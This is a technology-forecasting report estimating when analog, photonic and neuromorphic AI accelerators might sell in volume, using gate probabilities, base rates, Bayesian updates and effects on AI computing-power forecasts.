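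### Current expert forecasts for unconventional hardware

The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, a Swiss foundation that tracks emerging science, gives some of the boldest dates. In GESDA's *Unconventional Computing*, photonic hardware becomes a mainstream AI technology at the five-year horizon and a popular way to run "all kinds of AI models". The horizons for neuromorphic computing are:

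- five years: new memory-based chips for spiking networks reach commercial scale
- ten years: neuromorphic computing becomes the dominant approach for robots and other machines that sense and move
- 25 years: the technological basis of AI has shifted to neuromorphic hardware

GESDA doesn't define "mainstream" or give a starting date. If the five years end in December 2031 and sales of AI computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, even 1% of the market would be about 2 million H100-equivalents a quarter (20,000 × 2.5⁵ ≈ 1.95 million). Mainstream use would presumably need at least ten times that. Yole expects about a million optical processors by 2034, so the two forecasts conflict unless each processor does the work of many H100s. GESDA's timeline is also odd because photonics becomes mainstream for AI in five years but closes the gap with silicon only at the 25-year horizon. GESDA intends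 the horizons to inform discussion, which may be why they are so loose.

The roadmap in Banad (2026), *Emerging 2D Materials for Beyond von Neumann Computing*, is much easier to check. It covers materials one or a few atoms thick, such as graphene, and ends in 2031 with a demonstrator chip that would combine graphene transistors, an analog crossbar, spiking circuits and an optical output on one wafer. Researchers have built each part separately, but nobody has combined them. Banad sets numerical targets for 2030 and calls the schedule "deliberately aggressive".

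Even complete success would leave the technology at about readiness level 4. Successful NASA technologies typically took another eight to ten years to go from that level to level 9. At that pace, chips of this kind would be in routine use between about 2039 and 2041.

| Forecast | What it leaves open | A version somebody could score |
|---|---|---|
| Photonic hardware is mainstream for AI in five years | Start date, market share, whether optical links count | Chips that do most of their multiply-and-add operations with light supply 10% of AI computing power sold in the fourth quarter of 2031 |
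| Spiking chips reach commercial scale in five years | Quantity and type of customer | Customers buy at least 10,000 spiking chips with the new memory during 2031 |
| Neuromorphic computing dominates in robots in ten years | Which robots, and what "dominates" means | Most industrial robots sold in 2036 run their motion control on spiking chips |
| AI has shifted to neuromorphic hardware in 25 years | Market share | Spiking chips supply over half of AI computing power sold in 2051 |
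| A chip combines the atom-thin parts by 2031 | Yield, and who checks the result | By December 31, 2031, a published paper reports all four parts working on one wafer, with at least half the chips functional |

An expert can make such forecasts accountable by grading them in public, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks has done. On January 1, 2018, he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. Brooks (2019) graded them without changing the original text and planned to grade them again every year.

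### What the companies know

People inside a chip company can check a forecast against facts they seldom publish, such as manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work. If a wafer costs $10,000 and holds 100 chips, each working chip costs $125 at an 80% yield and $500 at a 20% yield, before packaging and testing. The company could publish the same excellent measurements from its best chip in either case. Insiders also know what price the company has quoted. The price of EnCharge's EN100, for example, is still not public.

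Customers' test results are usually confidential too. A laptop maker that tests an accelerator card and rejects it has no reason to announce the rejection, and the card's maker has a good reason to keep it quiet. Outsiders then see a partnership announcement but no report of the outcome.

A company's silence about its test results is weak evidence of trouble. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of good results, and would publish good results within six months 80% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time. If six months pass without news, the chance that the results were good falls to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 18%. The fall is much smaller for a company that rarely publishes anything, or whose customers are in defense.

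Companies can also keep successful projects secret. Google began using its TPU in its data centers in 2015, but an outsider in 2013 could not have known the project existed. A large cloud company could now be testing an analog or photonic chip under a confidential contract, so deployment forecasts should leave some room for such a surprise.

### Ranking the public signals

Outsiders can partly make up for what they cannot see by giving more weight to signals that are hard to fake. The order below is a judgment.

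| Signal, strongest first | What faking it would take | What it leaves open | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named customer confirms that it paid for the chips and uses them | The customer's cooperation in a lie | Whether it will buy more | Q.ANT's installations in Munich and Jülich, if the centers paid |
| An independent benchmark | A dishonest tester or a hand-picked chip | Yield, price and demand | ARIA's planned tests of Lumai's servers |
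| A volume order announced by the seller | A friendly buyer and a contract that it can cancel | Whether the buyer takes delivery | BrainChip's "production quantities", with no unit count |
| A funding round | Real money from investors | Whether the chip works | Unconventional AI's $475 million, raised before it had a chip |
| A press release | Almost nothing | Nearly everything | Quantum Computing Inc.'s NeuraWave, "open to orders" |

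A volume order is weaker evidence than a benchmark because sellers often announce orders that depend on the product meeting a specification. It would rank first if the customer confirmed it and then ordered again. Extropic's letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce is weaker than a volume order because it isn't binding.

Forecasters usually give funding rounds too much weight. Investors see confidential data before they commit, but they can profit overall from bets that mostly fail. Investors valued Unconventional AI at $4.5 billion. If they thought success would make the company worth $100 billion, a 4.5% chance of success would justify that price, ignoring the years of waiting. Mythic, which also had investors, ran out of cash in 2022.

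Several signals can also come from one source. A customer that owns shares in the chip company has a reason to praise the chip, so its endorsement and its investment shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) advises balancing sources against one another because none is free of bias. For a new chip, that means consulting competitors and potential customers as well as the company, while allowing for competitors' incentive to be pessimistic.

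### Insider knowledge and insider optimism

A chief executive knows the yield, price and test results, and so should be able to predict a launch better than any outsider, but also has reasons to announce an early date. An early date helps the company raise money, keep staff and persuade customers to wait instead of buying a rival product. The median delay of about 12 months in the companies' dated promises probably reflects both this incentive and ordinary overconfidence.

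Insiders sometimes underestimate a technology. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* describes technology forecasts as generally too optimistic, but reports that the success of wireless telephony surprised even some of its inventors and promoters. Company dates are useful to forecasters because a firm that expects its first product in 2028 is very unlikely to ship in 2027. They are best treated as the earliest plausible dates.

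Companies' statements about the past deserve more trust than their statements about the future, because a company that falsely reports having shipped chips risks accusations of fraud, while one that misses a target usually just sets another. Admissions that hurt the speaker are more credible still. Extropic's concession that its X0 chip was too small to be commercially useful is believable because the company gained nothing by making it. The Q.ANT chief executive's acknowledgment that a return on investment in language-model inference remains elusive is believable for the same reason. If he later claims that such returns are being made, a forecaster should wait for a paying customer to confirm it.

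For EnCharge, the most informative public event would be a laptop going on sale with its EN100 chip inside. The laptop maker would have seen the chip's yield, price and test results, and would have to pay for warranty claims if the chip failed.

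## Combining the evidence into a dated probability

Prototype grades, system tests and the history of past hardware all help predict when a chip will sell, but none of them gives a probability. One way to combine them is to divide the path to market into a few steps, estimate the chance of completing each one, and multiply. This section estimates the probability that, by December 31, 2030, at least one company will have sold 10,000 or more analog or photonic accelerators within 12 months to customers who mainly run language models on them. Accelerators in laptops and in data centers both count. All the inputs are illustrative, and readers can replace any they disagree with and recalculate.

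### Four gates for one company

| Gate | Probability | Evidence that sets it |
|---|---|---|
| The company has working silicon | 0.6 | Prototype grades, tape-out records and surveys of how often first chips work |
| The complete system has at least a 2-fold advantage at launch | 0.35 | System-level checks and the rate of digital progress |
| The company can manufacture in volume | 0.6 | Manufacturing readiness and the need for special materials or packaging |
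| Customers commit to buying it | 0.6 | Named customers, qualification results and what the largest buyers are doing |

The product is 0.6 × 0.35 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.076, or about 8%.

Each probability assumes that the company has passed the gates above it early enough to still meet the deadline. A laptop maker is much more likely to commit to an analog chip that works, halves its energy use and can be manufactured reliably than to one picked at random. Forecasters who forget these conditions get answers that are too low, and the error grows with the number of gates. Even a generous-sounding 0.7 for each of eight gates gives only 6%.

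The silicon gate allows for respins because hardly any team now avoids them. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of chip engineers, only 5% of those working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. The forecaster should therefore use the slower schedule given earlier, which allows 20 to 38 months from tape-out to volume production with one respin. To reach volume production by mid-2030, a company that needs 38 months has to tape out its commercial design by about April 2027, and one that needs 20 months has to do so by October 2028.

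Q.ANT shows what passing the silicon gate might look like. In November it ran a language model on its newest photonic processor and an AMD GPU, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*. The photonic processor replaced an attention layer in the model with Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies. Q.ANT plans to sell commercial systems in the second half of 2027. If that date slips by the 12 months typical of this industry, the company will still have two years left. But customers would have to adopt a model with a different kind of attention, which makes the later gates harder to pass.

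The advantage gate has the lowest probability because the rivals are strong and first attempts usually disappoint. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, write that first-generation chips are generally uncompetitive, and that Meta's and Microsoft's in-house AI chips, which are digital and well funded, have yet to succeed after much longer efforts than OpenAI's. They treat Jalapeño, OpenAI's first inference chip, as an exception. In tests with fairly short conversations, it produced more tokens per megawatt than Nvidia's Rubin had in July. Jalapeño is also digital, so it raises the standard an analog chip has to beat.

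Startups' claims, if true, would easily clear a 2-fold threshold. Mythic, for instance, claims a potential 100-fold efficiency gain over GPUs. But even if the analog part used no energy, reaching 100-fold would require the digital part, from Mythic's partner Videantis, to do the remaining 5% of the work with a fifth of the energy a GPU uses for it.

For manufacturing, 0.6 is a compromise between designs like EnCharge's, which ordinary factories can make, and photonic systems that need lasers and precise assembly.

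The probability for the customer gate would be higher if the largest buyers weren't designing their own chips. Google, Amazon and Microsoft already do, and Anthropic is starting to, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). OpenAI also decided against separate chips for reading prompts and generating answers, because the balance between the two jobs keeps changing and a fixed split could leave hardware idle. Lumai's optical servers depend on customers using separate hardware for the two jobs.

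### From one company to six

Five known companies could plausibly meet the conditions: EnCharge, Mythic, Lumai, Neurophos and Q.ANT. A sixth place allows for a company nobody is watching, or a secret project at a cloud provider. If their fates were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

1 − (1 − 0.076)⁶ ≈ 38%

Independence is a poor assumption for the advantage gate. All six companies have to beat the same digital chips on the same models. If digital performance doubles every year until 2030, or if most models become mixtures of experts that leave analog arrays idle, all six suffer together. Treating the advantage gate as one event that every company shares gives

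P = a × (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ)

where *a* is the shared gate, *b* is the product of the other three gates and *n* is the number of companies. With *a* = 0.35, *b* = 0.216 and *n* = 6, the result is about 27%.

The difference grows with the number of companies. Twelve independent companies would have a 61% chance of producing at least one success. With a shared gate the chance is 33%, and adding more companies can never raise it above 35%. Having many startups is therefore weaker evidence that one will succeed than it would be if their chances were independent.

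The companies' designs differ, which on its own would put the probability between the two cases. An optical server might beat GPUs at reading long prompts in a year when analog laptop cards don't beat any competing hardware. However, the other gates are partly shared too. A fall in investment could stop several companies before they reach production, and the same few cloud providers decide whether most of them have a customer. If all four gates were fully shared, six companies would give the same probability as one, which is 8%. These links lower the probability about as much as the differences between designs raise it, so 27% is a better starting point than 38%.

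The formula also shows that further research would be more useful on the advantage gate than on the silicon gate. Raising the silicon gate from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the final probability only from 27% to 30%. Setting the advantage gate to 0.2 gives 15%, and setting it to 0.5 gives 38%.

### Checking the answer against history

The eight technologies in the reference class, from the cryotron to HP's memristor, give a base rate. They spent a combined 292 years between first laboratory result and either lasting commercial use or the present. Three reached lasting use, a rate of about 1% a year. Five reached a first product of any kind, over a combined 237 years, or 2.1% a year. Analog and photonic computing are two technologies with four years left, so these rates give an 8% chance of lasting use and a 16% chance of a first product. Volume deployment is harder than a first product and easier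 than lasting use, so 12% is a reasonable estimate for it. The estimate is crude because it assumes that a technology's chances are the same at every age.

The NASA transition times give a separate estimate. They imply that a chip at readiness level 4 had a 9% chance of reaching level 9 by the end of 2030, or 22% if chips mature twice as fast as aerospace technology. The published machines graded earlier were at levels 2 and 3 for serving a large language model. Starting from level 2, the chances fall to 3% and 9%. Because volume deployment comes after level 9, 5% per company seems fair. Applying the shared advantage gate then gives a 21% chance that at least one of six companies reaches volume deployment.

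| Method | Chance for at least one company by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Gates with a shared advantage | 27% |
| Transition times | 21% |
| Base rate | 12% |

When estimates disagree, a forecaster should find the input that explains the gap before averaging them. For the gates to give 12%, the advantage gate would have to be 0.16 instead of 0.35. That would mean treating today's companies as no better placed than IBM's Josephson project or HP's memristor. Today's companies already have a market, but like the Josephson computer, they have to beat silicon that is improving very quickly. Neither argument seems strong enough to discard the other.

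The usual way to average such estimates is to take the geometric mean of their odds. The odds are 0.37, 0.27 and 0.14, so the geometric mean is 0.24, which gives a probability of **about 19%**. In the gate model, this is the same as lowering the advantage gate to 0.25, which reduces the chance for a single company to 5%. The calculations below start from these two figures.

Averaging makes sense here because the three estimates are fairly close. If the gates had given 60% and the base rate 5%, the most likely explanation would be a mistake, such as one method counting pilot projects and the other counting volume sales.

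### Sensors and training

The same model gives very different answers for other uses of the hardware.

| Use | Silicon | Advantage (shared) | Manufacture | Customers | Companies | At least one by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-power sensor chips | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 | 50% |
| Serving language models | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 | 19% |
| Training frontier models | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.4% |

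Sensor chips are furthest along, and Innatera's analog Pulsar has already moved beyond research. The models are small enough to fit on the chip, so slow external memory doesn't cancel the gain, and 10,000 chips is a modest order for a maker of earbuds or doorbells. The customer gate is still only 0.5 because such customers rarely disclose which chips they buy, and an unconfirmed deployment counts as a "no". A forecast that also counted digital event-based chips should be much higher because of BrainChip's shipments.

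Other low-power designs are at an earlier stage. The memory company Weebit Nano is offering researchers a platform for in-memory computing on its resistive-memory chips, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Weebit Nano opens ReRAM silicon to researchers exploring in-memory AI* (2026). A sale to a university laboratory would not raise the forecast probability of commercial use.

Training comes last because it constantly rewrites weights and because small errors can build up over a run that lasts for months. Even OpenAI, a well-funded newcomer to digital chips, did not design Jalapeño for training and, as Axios notes, still relies heavily on Nvidia for it. A laboratory that wanted to try an analog chip could use it for inference first, where a bad result means one poor answer instead of a ruined model.

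| Use | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-power sensor chips | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| Serving language models | 5% | 19% | 43% |
| Training frontier models | Near 0 | 0.4% | 4% |

For serving language models, the odds for 2028 and 2035 come from multiplying the middle column's odds by about a quarter and a little over 3, the same factors as in the NASA-based curve for a level 4 chip. The 43% is higher than any single shared gate would allow because by 2035 companies will have had time to build second-generation chips and try again to achieve the advantage. The 2028 and 2035 figures for sensors and training are judgments.

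### What news should do to the odds

A forecaster can revise these figures with Bayes' rule in its odds form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the news if the company will succeed, divided by the chance of seeing it if the company will fail. Suppose an independent laboratory tests a rack of unconventional chips against the best digital system on sale. The test might show a gain of at least 2-fold 60% of the time if the advantage is real, and 10% of the time if it isn't, because testers make mistakes and workloads vary. The ratio for a gain of that size is 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. For a smaller gain, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.44.

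| News | Estimate it changes | Likelihood ratio | Change in that estimate | Forecast for all six (19% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A press release claims a 10-fold gain | One company | About 1 | None | 19% |
| A named customer announces a paid pilot | One company | 2 | 5% to 10% | 21% |
| A named customer confirms a repeat order for thousands of chips | One company | 15 | 5% to 46% | At least 46% |
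| The first chips need a respin | One company | 0.95 | Almost none | 19% |
| A commercial tape-out slips by six months | One company | 0.5 | 5% to 3% | 18% |
| An independent rack test shows at least a 2-fold gain | Shared advantage gate | 6 | 25% to 67% | 51% |
| An independent rack test shows a smaller gain | Shared advantage gate | 0.44 | 25% to 13% | 10% |

A repeat order is much stronger evidence than a paid pilot, because many companies that eventually fail get a paid pilot but very few get a repeat order. A missed tape-out matters a lot to the forecast for that company but changes the overall forecast very little if the other five companies are still on schedule. The ratio for a missed tape-out is 0.5 because most companies miss dates, including some that succeed. It would be close to zero for a company that still had no commercial tape-out in late 2028, because the company would have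 run out of time.

A respin is almost uninformative because 95% of projects need one. A chip that worked the first time would be better evidence. If successful companies achieved this twice as often as other companies, the likelihood ratio would be 2.

The rack test has the largest effect because it bears on the gate that all the companies share. The table overstates this effect a little, since a poor result for an optical server is only weak evidence about an analog card. The first real rack test will probably be ARIA's test of Lumai's servers. According to a release that Photonics Online carried in November, the servers could cut the total cost of ownership to about a tenth of what it is for GPUs. The test result should change the forecast a great deal, while that claim should barely change it. Forecasters should write down their ratios before the result arrives, so that they aren't tempted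 to explain it away.

### AI that designs chips

AI now does a good deal of chip design, which could bring all these dates forward. The best evidence is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI (2026) reports took nine months from initial design to tape-out, with help from OpenAI's own models. Shan and colleagues put it at about 16 months counting from the first hiring, which is still very fast. AI assistance also made the chip's matrix engine 10% smaller.

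The time after tape-out was much less unusual. OpenAI taped out in November 2025, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the output at the end of 2027, about two years later. A revised version of the chip was already in the factory in August. The project will take about 40 months from first hiring to bulk production, of which design took nine. OpenAI also had a partner, Broadcom, with long experience of volume production.

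Smaller companies have reported more dramatic results. Architect Labs, a startup, used AI to design and verify a complete digital accelerator, Redwood, in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. Redwood runs on a reprogrammable chip, and the company projects that finished silicon would deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that AI agents also designed Frostbite, a new processor architecture with 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core. That figure also comes from tests before manufacture, and it falls to 3.83 times on the 15 workloads that AI hadn't tuned.

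Most chip teams use AI in a more limited way. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of 604 engineers reported using it beyond pilot projects, mostly for finding faults and writing tests, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. Verification, the work of checking a design before manufacture, takes about half of project time, so AI could still save a lot of time. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* also found most projects behind schedule. First-silicon success fell over the two years in which AI tools spread, but designs also became more complicated, and the survey can't establish a cause.

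By the rules of thumb given earlier, an ordinary chip takes 26 to 53 months to go from the start of commercial design to volume, including 12 to 24 months of design. If AI halved the design time, the total would fall by about 23%, to between 20 and 41 months. With that saving, a fast company that needs one respin could start its design as late as spring 2028 for the 2030 forecast, instead of autumn 2027.

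AI can't do much to speed up the steps after design. Fabrication still takes months, manufacturers have to learn to handle new materials, and customers qualify hardware on their own schedules, which may depend on the release of next year's laptop or the opening of a data center. Engineers also have to wait weeks or months to measure how much analog cells drift. Simulations can guide them, but customers will want the measurements.

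These steps also matter more for unconventional chips than for digital ones. Architect Labs' system generates files for digital logic, where a simulation can predict the chip's behavior almost exactly. An analog designer also has to predict how thousands of slightly different physical cells will behave.

AI also helps makers of competing digital chips. Burt (2026), in *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents*, reports that Nvidia is using agents in its chip engineering. Redwood is aimed at robots and drones, where makers of low-power analog chips hope to sell. If AI raises the yearly improvement in digital chips from 40% to 60%, an unconventional chip's advantage will disappear sooner.

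AI-assisted design may help newcomers most with software. OpenAI's coding model wrote the low-level code that let Jalapeño run DeepSeek's model, without help from the engineers who normally write it. If AI can do the same for an analog or photonic chip, switching will cost customers less, and they may accept a smaller advantage, such as 1.5-fold instead of 2-fold. A chip with a 5-fold advantage would have 2.7 years before the advantage became too small under the old assumptions, and 2.6 years if buyers accepted 1.5-fold and conventional chips improved faster. The two effects roughly cancel in this example, so AI-assisted design is a reason to move the dates forward by some months, but not to raise the advantage gate.

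### Using the result in a forecast of AI computing power

People who forecast the world's AI computing power need to know how much unconventional hardware will add to it. The rough answer is probability times market share times gain. More exactly, the expected addition is

p × s × (G − 1)

where *p* is the probability of deployment, *s* is the share of spending that goes to the new hardware and *G* is how much more computing it delivers per dollar. Subtracting 1 allows for the digital chips that the same money would have bought. If electricity is the limit instead of money, *s* should be a share of power and *G* a gain per watt. OpenAI designed Jalapeño for performance per watt because it is short of data-center power, according to Shan and colleagues.

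For 2030, take *p* = 0.19, *s* = 1% and *G* = 3. The expected addition is 0.19 × 0.01 × 2 ≈ 0.4%. The market for AI chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so this equals about a day and a half of growth. The 1% share is generous, since a company that sold 10,000 chips a year, each doing the work of ten H100s, would have about 0.03% of the market expected by the end of 2030.

The range of outcomes is wider by 2035, and a single average share would hide most of it. The next table therefore splits the 43% probability between an ordinary success and a breakthrough.

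| Outcome by the end of 2035 | Probability | Share of spending | Gain per dollar | Expected addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No volume deployment | 57% | 0 | – | 0 |
| A modest business | 41% | 1% | 3-fold | 0.8% |
| A breakthrough | 2% | 20% | 10-fold | 3.6% |

The total is about 4.4%, or two and a half weeks of market growth at the present rate. Four-fifths of it comes from an outcome with a 2% chance, and the most likely outcome adds nothing. A forecast of computing power up to 2030 can leave unconventional hardware out, because the uncertainty in present estimates of chip sales is far larger. A forecast for 2035 or later should keep the breakthrough as a separate scenario, because adding 4.4% to the central estimate would describe an outcome that almost certainly won't happen.
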